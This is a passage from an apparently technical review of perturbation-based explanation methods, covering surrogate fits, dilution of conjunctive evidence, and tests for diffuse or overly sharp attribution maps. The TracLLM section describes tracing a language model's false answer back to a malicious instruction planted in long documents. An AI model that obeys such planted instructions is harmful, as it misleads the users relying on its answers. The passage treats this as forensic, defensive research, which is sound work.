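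Redundant evidence is harder to read from a path. If any one of eight segments is enough for an output of 1, the path ends at the first visible segment it tests. All eight are visible in the intact image, so its path ends after one test and includes only one arbitrary segment. The other seven appear only on branches that the intact image does not follow.

The tree is trained on the same kind of samples as the linear surrogate. Programs normally build trees greedily, choosing the test that most reduces the error at each step. With 1,000 fair-coin samples, as calculated earlier, about four irrelevant segments are visible every time the whole pattern is. Nothing in the data separates these from the eight real ones, so the first test falls on an irrelevant segment about one time in three. With 2,800 samples, about 11 show the whole pattern, and the chance that at least one irrelevant segment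 is visible in all 11 is about 3 per cent. The tree should then find the right eight, provided the rest of the image adds little noise. Raising the keep probability to 0.9 requires fewer samples, because about 430 of 1,000 then show the whole pattern.

Building a program greedily can also miss a switch. In the switching model described earlier, x₆ decides whether the output is x₁ + x₂ or x₃ + x₄, and the average output is zero in both cases. Testing x₆ first therefore doesn't reduce the error, while testing whether x₁ is positive reduces it by about 9 per cent. A greedy program starts with one of x₁ to x₄ and tests x₆ only further down, if at all.

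*FAT Forensics* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Flach, 2019) describes how to explain a model's predictions on tabular data with a tree. The program samples points near the input with a method called MixUp, which ensures that they include more than one class. It labels these points with the original model, fits a tree to them, and reads off the path from the root to the input's leaf. The tree can also give an importance score for each feature in the surrounding region.

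*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) proposes NDT-LIME, which replaces a decision tree's abrupt tests with gradual ones. The method fits an ordinary tree to the perturbed samples and converts it into a small neural network, with one unit for each test and one for each leaf. Each test becomes tanh(γu), where u is the distance from the test's threshold and γ sets the sharpness. Gradient descent then adjusts all the tests and outputs together to reduce the weighted squared error. The resulting soft tree can follow a slope, which an ordinary tree has to approximate with steps.

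Bouyahia and Kalogeratos used three surrogates to explain a neural network with four hidden layers on eight tabular datasets. The table gives the R² of each surrogate on perturbed samples.

| Dataset | Linear | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
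| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| Ames housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Branching doesn't always improve a surrogate. The ordinary tree did much worse than the linear surrogate on the diabetes and Ames data, where the network was already close to linear, and the neural tree also did worse on Ames. The neural tree's explanations also varied more between runs. On the digits data, their average cosine similarity was 0.82, against 0.98 for the linear surrogate, although it was at least 0.93 on the other seven datasets.

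Bouyahia and Kalogeratos define the neural tree's explanation as its gradient at the input, which again gives the user one number per column. These numbers come from a surrogate that fits better, but only the path through the tree shows which conditions have to hold together.

### Interaction terms

Another option is to keep the sum and add terms for combinations. For the two-segment example from the beginning, the surrogate

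0.1 + 0.2z_A + 0.1z_B + 0.4z_A z_B

reproduces all four of the model's outputs. Half of the 0.8 for the original image comes from the product term, which counts only when both segments are visible. The additive surrogate split that 0.4 equally between A and B.

Pair terms are less useful for larger patterns. For a conjunction of p segments under fair-coin sampling, the best surrogate with terms for up to m segments explains [C(p,1) + … + C(p,m)] / (2^p − 1) of the variance.

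| Segments in the conjunction | Single segments only | With pairs | With pairs and triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 43% | 86% | 100% |
| 4 | 27% | 67% | 93% |
| 8 | 3% | 14% | 36% |

An image with 72 segments has 2,556 pairs and 59,640 triples, so 1,000 samples cannot determine even the pair terms without a strong assumption that most of them are zero. A shortlist of eight segments is manageable because it has only 28 pairs, and the 256 ways of showing or hiding those segments determine their interactions of every order. The shortlist is hard to choose, though, because an additive run may have diluted the weights of segments that belong on it.

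### Forcing the surrogate to match the original prediction

LIME's surrogate can badly miss the prediction it is meant to explain, as it did for the eight-segment conjunction. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) rule out this kind of mismatch. They describe each input by yes-or-no conditions, such as whether income is at least 65,000, coded +1 and −1. An explanation w of the prediction f(x) must then satisfy two constraints:

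w · x = f(x), with at most k non-zero coefficients.

They call the first constraint anchoring. KernelSHAP also satisfies it, but Shapley values are generally spread over every feature the model uses, so keeping only the k largest violates the constraint.

The quantity their method targets is relevance error. Suppose an explanation of a loan approval uses only income and debt. Its relevance error is the share of sampled applicants with the same answers on those two conditions who get a different decision. For numerical outputs, it is the average of

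¼ × (f(z) − f(x))²

over the samples z for which w · z = w · x, meaning those that the explanation cannot tell apart from the input.

Koriche and colleagues prove that minimising relevance error directly is computationally intractable for neural networks. Their algorithms instead minimise fidelity error, the average of ¼(w · z − f(z))² over all samples. Each feature in a sample independently keeps its value with probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), which is 0.73 at σ = 1.

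With anchoring, fidelity error limits how large relevance error can be. If a sample z matches the input x on all k chosen features, the surrogate predicts exactly f(x) for it, so its error is the difference between f(z) and f(x). At least a fraction q^k of the samples match in this way. Relevance error is therefore at most 1/q^k times fidelity error, or 4.8 times for five features at σ = 1.

One of the two algorithms is a mixed-integer program. Each feature gets an on-off variable that controls whether its coefficient may differ from zero, at most k of these may be on, and a commercial solver searches for the best combination. The other algorithm, iterative hard thresholding, starts with the whole prediction on the intercept. It then takes a step that reduces the squared error, moves to the nearest set of coefficients that satisfies both constraints, and repeats these two steps 5,000 times.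 The solver proved its answer optimal on every task with up to 69 binary features, but on only 2 of 60 larger ones within its two-minute limit. Thresholding took at most 0.14 seconds on a graphics processor and found almost equally good fits.

Koriche and colleagues compared both with LIME on 16 tabular datasets, using ten inputs from each, five coefficients per explanation and 5,000 samples. LIME missed the original prediction in all 160 cases. It had lower fidelity error on most datasets because it could fit the other samples better without having to match that prediction. But its relevance error was higher than the solver's on 15 datasets and equal on the other, with a median ratio of 1.3. On credit approvals, relevance error was 0.043 for LIME and 0.007 for the solver.

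They then varied the number of samples on four of the datasets. On all four, both of their algorithms had lower relevance error with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000. More samples could not help LIME here because it was already close to the best solution for a different objective.

This is an advantage for a user who wants a short list of conditions that keep a prediction unchanged, but it is weaker evidence about the coefficients. Unless some coefficients cancel, w · z equals w · x only when z matches the input on every chosen feature, so relevance error depends on which features the explanation uses and hardly at all on the sizes of their coefficients. Anchoring probably helps because it favours features that support the prediction. LIME also picks features with large effects in the opposite direction, and holding those fixed does little to preserve the prediction.

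Suppose the surrogate for the conjunction is fitted to fair-coin samples and may use only an intercept and the eight pattern segments. Anchoring it, so that it must predict 1 for the intact image, raises each segment's effect from 0.008 to 0.22. But the mean squared error over the samples rises from 0.004 to 0.107, because the surrogate's predictions now range from −0.78 to 1 while the model outputs 0 for almost every sample. Without the limit on the number of features, the regression would spread the amount needed to reach 1 over all 72 segments. Each irrelevant segment would get 0.026 and each pattern segment 0.034, so the larger effects depend as much on the limit as on anchoring.

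### Searching for a sufficient set

For a classifier, relevance error is one minus the precision used by Anchors, a rule-based method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018. As Koriche and colleagues describe it, Anchors looks for a set of features that, when held fixed while the others vary, nearly always keeps the model's label the same. It adds features until the estimated precision passes a threshold, keeping several promising sets at each step. The resulting rule has a measured success rate and no coefficients to dilute. It may be long, since nothing limits its length and a rule that fixes every feature is always perfectly precise.

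On the eight-segment conjunction, only the complete set would pass a threshold of 0.95, because fixing seven segments gives a precision of 1/2. Finding that set is difficult, because fixing one correct segment only raises the precision from 1/256 to 1/128, and with 1,000 samples for each candidate that difference is only slightly larger than its standard error. With eight redundant segments, fixing any one of them gives a precision of 1, so Anchors can stop there and leave out the other seven.

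For images, extremal perturbation methods fix how much of the image stays visible, then search for the mask of that area that gives the highest class score. They use the model's gradient to adjust the mask, so they need access to the model's internals.

Subset search needs only the model's outputs. The usual greedy version starts with every segment hidden and repeatedly reveals the one that raises the score most. Ranking all 64 segments this way takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 queries. Greedy search can miss segments that help only in combination. If the score rises only when eight particular segments are all visible, its first seven choices are guesses.

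*A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two better starting points for the greedy search. One, CoPAIR, merges neighbouring segments into coarse groups, scores each group alone, and tests all pairs of the highest-scoring groups. If pairing adds too little, CoPAIR keeps the best single group, and if the score is still too low, it adds one more group. It then orders the fine segments inside the chosen groups, keeps enough of them to preserve most of the score, and returns the rest to the greedy search. This assumes that single groups and pairs account for most of the early score. Like larger segments, coarse groups reduce the number of parts in a pattern, but they also include background.

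TRACE, their other method, searches for a mask that shows exactly k fine segments. It draws many such masks, runs the model on each, and keeps the highest-scoring share. It then makes the segments that recur in those masks more likely to be chosen and draws again. After a fixed number of rounds it returns the best mask it has tried, which can serve as the explanation or as the start of a greedy ranking.

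In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, starting the greedy search from a TRACE mask raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889 (the score is higher when a ranking restores the model's answer early). They also tested single masks on RePOPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in a picture. One TRACE mask repaired 94.44 per cent of cases for the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct and 96.00 per cent for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. These rates show that TRACE can find a small mask that changes the answer. They are weaker evidence that the original answer depended on the mask's segments, because a search over many masked images may also pick a mask whose outline or fill happens to raise the score.

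TRACE still depends on partial patterns receiving partial scores. A random mask showing 16 of 64 segments contains a given set of eight about once in 340,000 draws. If the evidence is a strict conjunction of those eight, every score is zero until such a mask is drawn, so there is nothing to guide the sampling probabilities. Hiding one segment of the intact image at a time finds the set far more easily, whereas redundant evidence requires showing one segment at a time. Gu and colleagues define a score that combines the effect of showing a set alone with the effect of removing it, but their main experiments use only the first part.

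### Averaging only the largest effects

A less drastic change is to keep the Shapley procedure but discard the uninformative contributions. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) do this in *TracLLM* to find the passages in long documents that led a language model to a given answer, for example after an attacker has planted a false instruction. They too describe averaged scores as "diluted".

Suppose the answer is that Alice is taller than Charlie, and the evidence is in two passages, "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie". Adding the second passage raises the probability of the answer only if the first is already there. The Shapley value averages the second passage's contributions over the different orders in which passages can be added, including those where it comes before the first and doesn't raise the probability. TracLLM averages only the largest 20 per cent of each passage's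 contributions, so with 20 random orders it averages the largest four.

With many orders, this raises each passage's score from 0.5 to 1 if the answer needs both passages. In an eight-part conjunction, each part contributes 1 in one eighth of the orders and 0 in the rest, so its score rises from 0.125 to 0.625.

Keeping only large values also introduces an upward bias. If an irrelevant passage's contributions scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, their full average approaches zero as more orders are sampled, but the average of the largest fifth approaches 0.14. The bias can even change a score's sign. A passage that raises the probability by 0.5 in a fifth of the orders and lowers it by 0.5 in the rest has an average effect of −0.3, but TracLLM's rule gives it +0.5. The scores also no longer add up to the model's output. For example, eight parts scoring 0.625 each total 5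 when the output is 1. The scores are best read as a ranking of what can matter in some context.

TracLLM saves queries by scoring groups of passages. It keeps the best five groups, splits them in half and repeats until each contains one passage. It does this with three scores: the passage's effect on its own, the loss when it is removed, and the trimmed Shapley value. It then doubles the removal score and takes the largest of the three as the final score, which adds to the upward bias.

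Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on documents of about 11,000 words from the MuSiQue dataset, with the same malicious instruction inserted five times. Each method named five passages. TracLLM's precision (the share of those passages that were malicious) was 0.94, compared with 0.72 for a version of LIME and 0.68 for Shapley values from five orders. Removing one passage at a time had a precision of 0.17, because the other copies still produced the false answer. But ordinary Shapley values from 20 orders reached 0.95, so most of the shortfall with five orders came from noise rather than from averaging itself. TracLLM's advantage over the 20-order version was speed, since it took 404 seconds per answer instead of 1,876.

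Their direct test of trimming had similar results. On MuSiQue, precision and recall improved only slightly as they kept a smaller share of the contributions. The largest gain they report was on another dataset, where both rose from 0.78 to 0.90. They chose 20 per cent instead of 5 because the results were more stable.

Other tests of TracLLM used planted pairs of passages that produced the false answer only together. In one, TracLLM found 95 per cent of them, while scoring each passage alone found 14 per cent. This shows the value of testing passages in combination, but it doesn't show that trimming helped, because the comparison didn't include ordinary Shapley values.

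A simplified version in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) drops the Shapley part. Each passage's score is the larger of its effect when it is the only passage and twice the loss when it alone is removed. This catches both extremes, full redundancy and strict conjunction, but misses everything between them. If an answer needs any four of eight passages, one passage alone has no effect and removing one causes no loss, so all eight score zero.

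### Sorting responses before averaging them

An average can also be small because opposing effects cancel, and taking absolute values only hides each effect's direction. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) sorts the responses into three kinds before averaging.

DECAF compares two inputs that differ in one respect, such as the same object on two backgrounds. Both start from the same uninformative image, often a blurred one, and become clearer in matching stages. At each stage t, the program records the difference r(t) between the model's scores for the two. The difference at the end, when both are complete, is d. The sorting rule is:

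- If d is at least as large as a chosen threshold, ignoring its sign, each r(t) with the same sign as d counts as evidence, and each r(t) with the opposite sign counts as contradiction.
- If d is smaller than the threshold, every r(t) counts as fragility.

For example, suppose the differences at four stages are 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the last of which is d. Their plain average is 0.15 and their average size is 0.25. DECAF divides the 0.25 into 0.20 of evidence and 0.05 of contradiction, and the third part is zero. The three parts always add up to the average size, and calculating them needs no extra queries.

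The rule separates two cases that LIME and Shapley values cannot. Suppose one copy of an image shows a chosen segment and the other hides it, while the remaining segments appear in both copies in random order. If the segment belongs to an eight-part conjunction, the copies differ only once the other seven parts are visible. The difference averages 0.125 and lasts to the end, so DECAF counts it as evidence. If the eight segments are redundant, the copies differ only while the other seven are hidden. The difference again averages 0.125, but it ends at zero, so DECAF counts it as fragility. "Fragility" is an odd name for this case, since any of the other seven segments can support the prediction. The evidence score for the conjunction is also still as diluted as the Shapley value, but DECAF separately records the final difference d, which has its full value of 1.

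To test the contradiction score, the researcher You trained models on simple three-dimensional scenes in which the effect of an object's colour stayed the same, disappeared or reversed when the wall changed. Across 30 models, how often labels swapped had a correlation of 0.961 with the contradiction score and −0.036 with the average size of the response.

The main audit used ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in which researchers had replaced the background and kept the object. It covered 72 classifiers, 24 of them existing models and 48 trained for the audit with different kinds of background. Three behaviours served as the standard of comparison:

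- Background reliance: a new background changed a correct prediction or cut the probability of the right class by at least 0.20.
- Background switching: the model changed its answer to the class that normally goes with the new background.
- Hidden sensitivity: the new background made almost no difference, but other corruptions of the background did.

The audit then made 8,289 comparisons between cases whose average response sizes differed by no more than 5 per cent. In 96.4 per cent of them, the largest of the three DECAF scores corresponded to a behaviour that was present. The figure for response size alone was 35.0 per cent.

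That gap overstates what the stages add. A single number that is nearly equal across the cases can do little better than chance at choosing among three options. DECAF also uses the final difference, which helps define the behaviours. Hidden sensitivity, for example, applies only to pairs with a final difference below 0.02. The final difference alone identified background reliance better than the evidence score did, with an AUC of 0.960 against 0.930. The fragility score did improve on response size for hidden sensitivity, with an AUC of 0.878 against 0.433. In the audit's comparison within narrow bands of response size, which did not select matched cases, DECAF's average AUC was 0.677, compared with 0.517 for response size.

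Revealing the images patch by patch, instead of fading them in from a blur, made the average response about 1.8 times as large. Evidence hardly changed, but contradiction also grew by a factor of about 1.8, and fragility more than quadrupled. Model rankings by response size correlated at only 0.17 to 0.26 between the two procedures, while rankings by evidence correlated at 0.77 to 0.86. Averaging absolute responses over masks would therefore have led to quite different conclusions about the same models, depending on the procedure.

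DECAF can also rank the parts of one image by their evidence scores. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds with replaceable parts, scores from nine stages correlated at 0.406 with the measured effect of replacing each part, compared with 0.324 for the final difference alone. On ImageNet photographs, where the test deleted the same patches in the same way as the explanation, the correlations were 0.379 and 0.371. A single deletion from the intact image was therefore nearly as good on ImageNet, and it needed far fewer queries.

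## Checking whether a diffuse explanation is diluted and whether a sharper one is true

A faint or scattered map does not always mean that averaging has weakened the evidence. The model may really use the whole image, or the run may have had too few samples. As Knab and colleagues note, someone looking at an unstable explanation can't tell which part of the process made it unstable. Six tests, in this order, narrow down the cause:

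1. Run the explanation ten times with new random seeds, keeping the segments and settings fixed.
2. Pool the ten runs into one large sample and fit the surrogate again.
3. Check how well the surrogate predicts the model's outputs on masks left out of the fit, and on the original image.
4. Repeat the run at keep probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 or, for a table, at several bandwidths.
5. Hide the suspected region and leave everything else visible. Then show that region alone.
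6. Plant a pattern of known size and position, and see whether the explanation finds it.

With 1,000 samples per run, the first four steps take 12,000 model queries for one image. Hiding and showing a region takes a few dozen more, and the simplest kind of planting takes none.

### Five causes of a diffuse map

Suppose eight segments of the 72-segment image show a bird. Each of these models could produce a diffuse map:

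- Dilution by masks: the output is 1 if all eight bird segments are visible and 0 otherwise.
- Mixed behaviours: while a certain patch of sky is visible, the output is the visible share of the bird. With that patch hidden, it is the visible share of a branch, which also covers eight segments.
- Sampling noise: each bird segment adds 0.02, but a random fill makes the outputs vary with a standard deviation of 0.2.
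- Spread-out evidence: every segment adds a small amount, 1/72 on average.
- Noise-cancelling features: glare brightens the whole photograph, so the model subtracts the average brightness of the other 64 segments (0.8) from that of the bird (1.0). Hidden segments are black, with a brightness of zero.

The table gives the expected results, assuming equal sample weights and no ridge penalty.

| Test | Dilution by masks | Mixed behaviours | Sampling noise | Spread-out evidence | Noise-cancelling features |
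|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two runs of 1,000 samples | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation between two runs of 10,000 samples | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| R² of the surrogate, with many samples | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| Surrogate's prediction for the original image (model's output) | 0.035 (1) | 1 (1) | 0.16 (0.16) | 1 (1) | 0.2 (0.2) |
| Bird segment's coefficient at q = 0.5, then at q = 0.9 | 0.008, 0.48 | 0.06, 0.11 | 0.02, 0.02 | 0.014, 0.014 | 0.125, 0.125 |
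| Output with only the bird hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | −0.8 |
| Output with only the bird visible | 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Planted effect of 0.02 in one segment, in standard errors | 5 | 2.5 | 1.6 | exact | exact |

The correlation between runs equals the variance of the true coefficients across the 72 segments divided by the sum of that variance and the squared standard error. For dilution by masks, the variance is about 6 millionths and the squared standard error is about 15 millionths, so the correlation is 6/21, or 0.29.

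Sampling noise and dilution by masks look alike in the first three rows. Raising the keep probability to 0.9 distinguishes them, because it makes the diluted coefficient about 60 times as large and leaves the noisy one unchanged. Dilution is also the only cause here that leaves the surrogate's output far from the model's on the original image.

The table's first column is for a model that needs all eight segments. If any one of them were enough, the coefficient would instead rise at a low keep probability, and the surrogate would predict 0.96 for the fully hidden image, where the model outputs 0.

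With mixed behaviours, the bird and the branch get equal coefficients at a keep probability of 0.5, and the map is stable, so more samples don't help. At 0.9, the bird's coefficients rise to 0.11 and the branch's fall to 0.01. The two halves of the fifth test also give conflicting results. Hiding the bird removes the whole output, but showing it alone gives zero because the sky is hidden too. For tabular data, narrowing the bandwidth serves the same purpose as raising the keep probability.

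### Repeat runs and sample size

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) scores repeat runs by averaging the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, over every pair of runs. This can make a good explanation look unreliable. Suppose two runs both put the eight bird segments at the top and rank the 64 irrelevant segments in random order. Their Spearman correlation is only about 0.3, because most of the ranking is noise. Lindl and colleagues scored only the ten segments with the largest average coefficients, ignoring sign. That avoids the problem but misses instability in the rest of the map. Both the correlation and the number of top segments that two runs share are worth reporting.

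Ten runs are probably enough to estimate how stable an explanation is. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that its stability estimates for LIME and SHAP changed little with the number of runs, although with only five runs, features in one dataset looked somewhat easier to tell apart than they were.

The number of samples can matter much more. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) used LIME on a network that classifies cancer pathology reports of up to 3,000 words. With the default 5,000 samples, the explanation of the same report changed from run to run. After rerunning LIME on hundreds of reports, they judged that about 50,000 samples were close to the minimum for repeatable results. This raised the time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes, or roughly 80 hours for 1,000 reports.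 They switched to a method based on the network's gradients, which took 50 minutes for 1,000 reports and gave explanations that compared well with LIME's.

Taking ten times as many samples reduces the standard error by a factor of about three, which is often enough to make an unstable ranking stable. But the coefficients still converge to the same averages, so a diluted coefficient stays small. In Koriche and colleagues' comparison, LIME did worse with 100,000 samples than other methods did with 100.

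### Reading the surrogate's fidelity

Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, explained networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. They divided each image into at most 150 segments and used 1,200 samples with a keep probability of 0.7. At that probability, an eight-segment conjunction has a coefficient of 0.08, ten times its value at 0.5. They also measured the surrogate's fit separately for each image, because the coefficients of a badly fitting surrogate do not explain the network. An average over a dataset would hide the images it fits poorly.

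The fit needs checking on masks that the regression has not used. With 150 segments and 1,200 samples, an ordinary regression explains about 12 per cent of the variance in pure noise. With 72 segments and 1,000 samples the figure is 7 per cent, so the true R² of 0.03 for the diluted bird would look like 0.10. Since the first test produced ten runs, the user can fit the surrogate to one and score it on another without new queries.

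A high R² doesn't rule out dilution either. Suppose the model adds the bird detector to many additive effects, which together have a standard deviation of 0.3 and so a variance of 0.09. The detector's variance is only 0.004, because the complete bird appears in so few samples. The surrogate's R² is then 0.96, but its prediction for the original image is too low by 0.96, so it misses nearly all of the 1 that the detector adds there. This is why the third test includes the original image.

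### Hiding and showing the suspected region

The suspected region might come from a run at another keep probability, or from knowledge of the subject. Hiding it is informative only when compared with hiding other regions of the same size. In the conjunction example, a random set of eight segments has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one bird segment, and hiding just one reduces the output to zero. Most random regions would therefore look as important as the bird. Showing a region alone is a much more specific test, because only one of about 12 billion possible sets of eight contains the whole bird.

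The reverse is true when the evidence is redundant. Showing eight random segments reveals at least one bird segment 63 per cent of the time, and one is enough to produce the full output. The full output is lost only when the whole bird is hidden. Hiding and showing each of twenty random regions once takes 40 queries and gives a fair comparison in both cases.

The fill used to cover a region can still make the test misleading. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) describes an aerial photograph that a network labelled "agricultural land" with 0.90 confidence. Covering part of the farmland in black raised the confidence to 0.99. The remaining fields still supported the label, and the black rectangle was unlike anything in a normal aerial photograph. Repeating the test with a different fill would show whether the result depends on the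 black patch.

### Planting a pattern

Planting a pattern takes the least computation when the user alters the recorded outputs. The user adds 0.02 to the output for each tested mask that leaves a chosen segment visible, fits the surrogate again and checks whether that segment's coefficient stands out. The last row of the table shows that the coefficient would stand out under dilution by masks but not under heavy sampling noise.

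The user can also plant a conjunction by adding 1 to the model's output whenever eight chosen segments are all visible. With a keep probability of 0.5 and 1,000 samples, the coefficients of those segments are at most two standard errors above zero, as the signal-to-noise formula predicts. If the planted pattern doesn't appear in the new map, the lack of a compact region in the original map is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use one. This checks the sampling and the regression, but not the choice of segments or fill.

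A fuller test is to plant the pattern in the training data. Bolaños and colleagues took recordings of emotional speech and added coughs to the ones labelled "happy". Training on these recordings raised a network's AUC for the "happy" class from 0.76 to 0.94, presumably because the network had learned to use the coughs as a cue. An explanation based on a random forest, a surrogate that averages many decision trees, then located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92.

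They also explained a network trained on the original speech, using the same altered recording. In the example they show, the explanation mainly highlighted the word "great" and gave the cough a little weight. This is a useful control because a method that reacted to any unusual sound would have highlighted the cough for both networks. But a cough is easy to find because it is short, self-contained and probably sufficient by itself, so the result doesn't show that the method would find evidence spread over several separated sounds.

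### A benchmark with known event times

The coughs supplemented a larger benchmark in which Bolaños and colleagues knew when each sound occurred. Its five tasks were detecting the word "little" in read speech, detecting speech, music or dogs in everyday recordings, and counting kick drums in artificial sequences of ten drum hits. They explained 44 to 71 recordings per task, using only those the model had classified correctly, since a wrong answer might rest on something other than the event.

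The three surrogates compared were a random forest, a linear regression and a version of KernelSHAP. Each gave every segment an importance score, and the AUC measured how often segments inside the known event scored higher than segments outside it.

All three scored well above chance on every task, and almost 1 for the spoken word. The random forest scored highest on each. Bolaños and colleagues think this suggests that linear surrogates miss interactions between segments, which fits the dilution account. But a random forest's importance scores have no sign, so they do not show whether a sound raised or lowered the prediction.

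The known event times are only a proxy for what the model uses. A drum hit, for example, has most of its energy at the start and then fades. When Bolaños and colleagues counted only the first quarter of a second as the event, the best surrogate's AUC on the drum task rose to nearly 1. The methods ranked the same either way, so the original, rougher labels were good enough for comparing them.

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if dilution shrank every coefficient to a hundredth of its size without changing the order. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that these explanations highlight the right place, but it doesn't test whether the attributions are the right size.

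### False attributions despite a good fit

In the glare example, the surrogate reproduces the model perfectly and every run gives the same map, yet 44 per cent of the map's total absolute weight falls outside the bird. The background contains no evidence of a bird, but it gets weight because the model uses it to remove the glare.

In statistics, a suppressor variable is a feature that helps a prediction without being related to the thing predicted. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives a simple example. One sensor records a signal plus interference, x₁ = s + d, and another records only the interference, x₂ = d. The model recovers the signal by computing x₁ − x₂, so the two features have weights of 1 and −1. A user might wrongly conclude from the second weight that the second sensor also picks up the signal.

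Their method, PatternLocal, corrects this in three steps. It fits a local surrogate with weights w, as LIME does. It then applies the surrogate to real training examples near the input, giving each a score ỹ = w · x. Finally, it replaces each feature's weight with

aⱼ = cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (var(ỹ) + λ),

where the covariance and variance favour nearby examples and λ is a penalty that stabilises the estimate. In the two-sensor case, ỹ equals s. The first sensor varies with s and the second does not, so with no penalty and a very wide neighbourhood the attributions become 1 and 0.

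The width of the neighbourhood also affects the attributions. Gjølbye and colleagues' derivation for a similar example uses the covariances of the whole dataset, but giving more weight to nearby examples changes those covariances. If s and d are independent and normal with a variance of 1, and an example at distance D has weight exp(−D²/2h²), the second sensor's attribution is −1/(1 + h²) times the first's. This ratio is −0.1 at h = 3, −0.5 at h = 1 and −0.92 at h = 0.3. A narrow neighbourhood may recover local evidence, but it also removes most of the correction.

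Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images in which the class depended on block shapes hidden in noise. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes. When the shapes moved and rotated, it also did best in uncorrelated noise, but in smooth noise two simple edge filters did as well or better. In another test with the shape combinations, the gap between PatternLocal and LIME widened as the noise became more correlated between pixels, which is when suppressors are most useful to the model.

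The results on brain scans with artificial lesions are weaker. The table shows how far an explanation's weight lies from the true lesions, as a fraction of the greatest possible distance, and what share of the weight falls outside the lesions. Lower values are better on both measures.

| Method | Distance, whole map | Distance, only scores above 0.9 | Weight outside lesions, whole map | Weight outside lesions, only scores above 0.9 |
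|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 97% | 83% |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 97% | 98% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 89% | 54% |
| Laplace edge filter | 0.131 | 0.185 | 96% | 100% |

On the whole map, PatternLocal is barely better than LIME and worse than the edge filter. It has the shortest distance only after thresholding, and even then most of its weight lies outside the lesions. Gjølbye and colleagues justify thresholding by arguing, reasonably, that users look mainly at the strongest segments. They also tuned the methods' settings against the known shapes and lesions, which an ordinary user can't do.

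PatternLocal and LIME measure different things. In the glare example, hiding the background changes the model's output, so LIME's attribution correctly describes the model. It is wrong only if read as a claim about where the evidence for a bird is. To tell whether a region that affects the output is also evidence for the label, the user needs labelled data, in which a suppressor's brightness should be unrelated to the label. Similarly, Re Depaolini and Hasson found that networks that predicted human ratings about equally well often had quite different maps, so even a stable map of one network was weak evidence about what people had noticed.

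### Maps that are too sharp

An explanation can also make broad evidence look narrow. Rezaei, Halev and Liu (2025), in *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation*, trained networks on artificial time series in which the class depended on a short shape, on a sine wave running through the whole series, or on both. For a series with the sine wave, LIME highlighted a few isolated time steps. Someone reading this explanation would conclude that the network was reacting to brief events.

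The cause was LIME's tendency to produce sparse explanations, in which only a few features have nonzero coefficients. Many time steps carried similar evidence, and each run selected a different few. When Rezaei and colleagues combined 100 runs with different seeds, the whole wave appeared. They show this for one example and give no score. Even 100 runs might miss some steps. If each run kept 10 of 500 equally important steps at random, a given step would appear in two of the 100 runs on average, and about 13 per cent of the steps would appear in none.

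They also had a way to detect the problem without knowing the right answer. A signal cannot be narrow in both time and frequency. If it is non-zero at N_t of its N time steps and contains N_f frequencies, then

N_t × N_f ≥ N.

The number of time steps a signal occupies, multiplied by the number of frequencies it contains, must be at least the length of the series. A pure tone therefore fills the whole series, and a click that lasts one step contains every frequency. Rezaei and colleagues produced one explanation over time steps and another over frequencies, then checked whether the pair broke this limit, allowing for small non-zero values. If the explanations for a 500-step series mark ten steps and ten frequencies as important, the product is only 100, so they cannot describe the same feature.

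That can be a real finding when a network uses both a short shape and a wave. But LIME produced sparse maps whatever the evidence looked like. Depending on the network and the kind of series, its explanations broke the limit for 64 to 100 per cent of the artificial series, including series with only one of the two features. Explanations based on the network's plain gradient never broke it.

The same can happen with images. If all 72 segments contribute equally, KernelSHAP's default limit of ten features still produces a compact map. Combining runs or removing the limit would show that the evidence is spread out, but neither would restore a diluted conjunction, because every run estimates the same small coefficients.

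Sharpness is not evidence of accuracy, and choosing the map with the higher sharpness score can mean choosing the wrong one. Klotz and colleagues compared two explanations of an aerial photograph that was almost entirely forest. One highlighted the forest evenly and scored 0.08 for sparseness, while the other concentrated on a small patch and scored 0.47, although that patch was no more forest-like than the rest.

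### Why deletion and insertion scores can favour the method they judge

Deletion and insertion scores track the model's output as a program hides segments in order of importance (deletion) or reveals them in that order (insertion). They are popular because neither requires a known answer. But both query the model on altered images much like those used to produce the explanation.

If the fill disturbs the model, a method that uses it will assign the most importance to the segments where the disturbance is greatest. A deletion score that uses the same fill causes the same disturbance, so it appears to confirm the explanation. Ademi and colleagues observed this effect when explanations scored best if evaluated with the same fill used to produce them.

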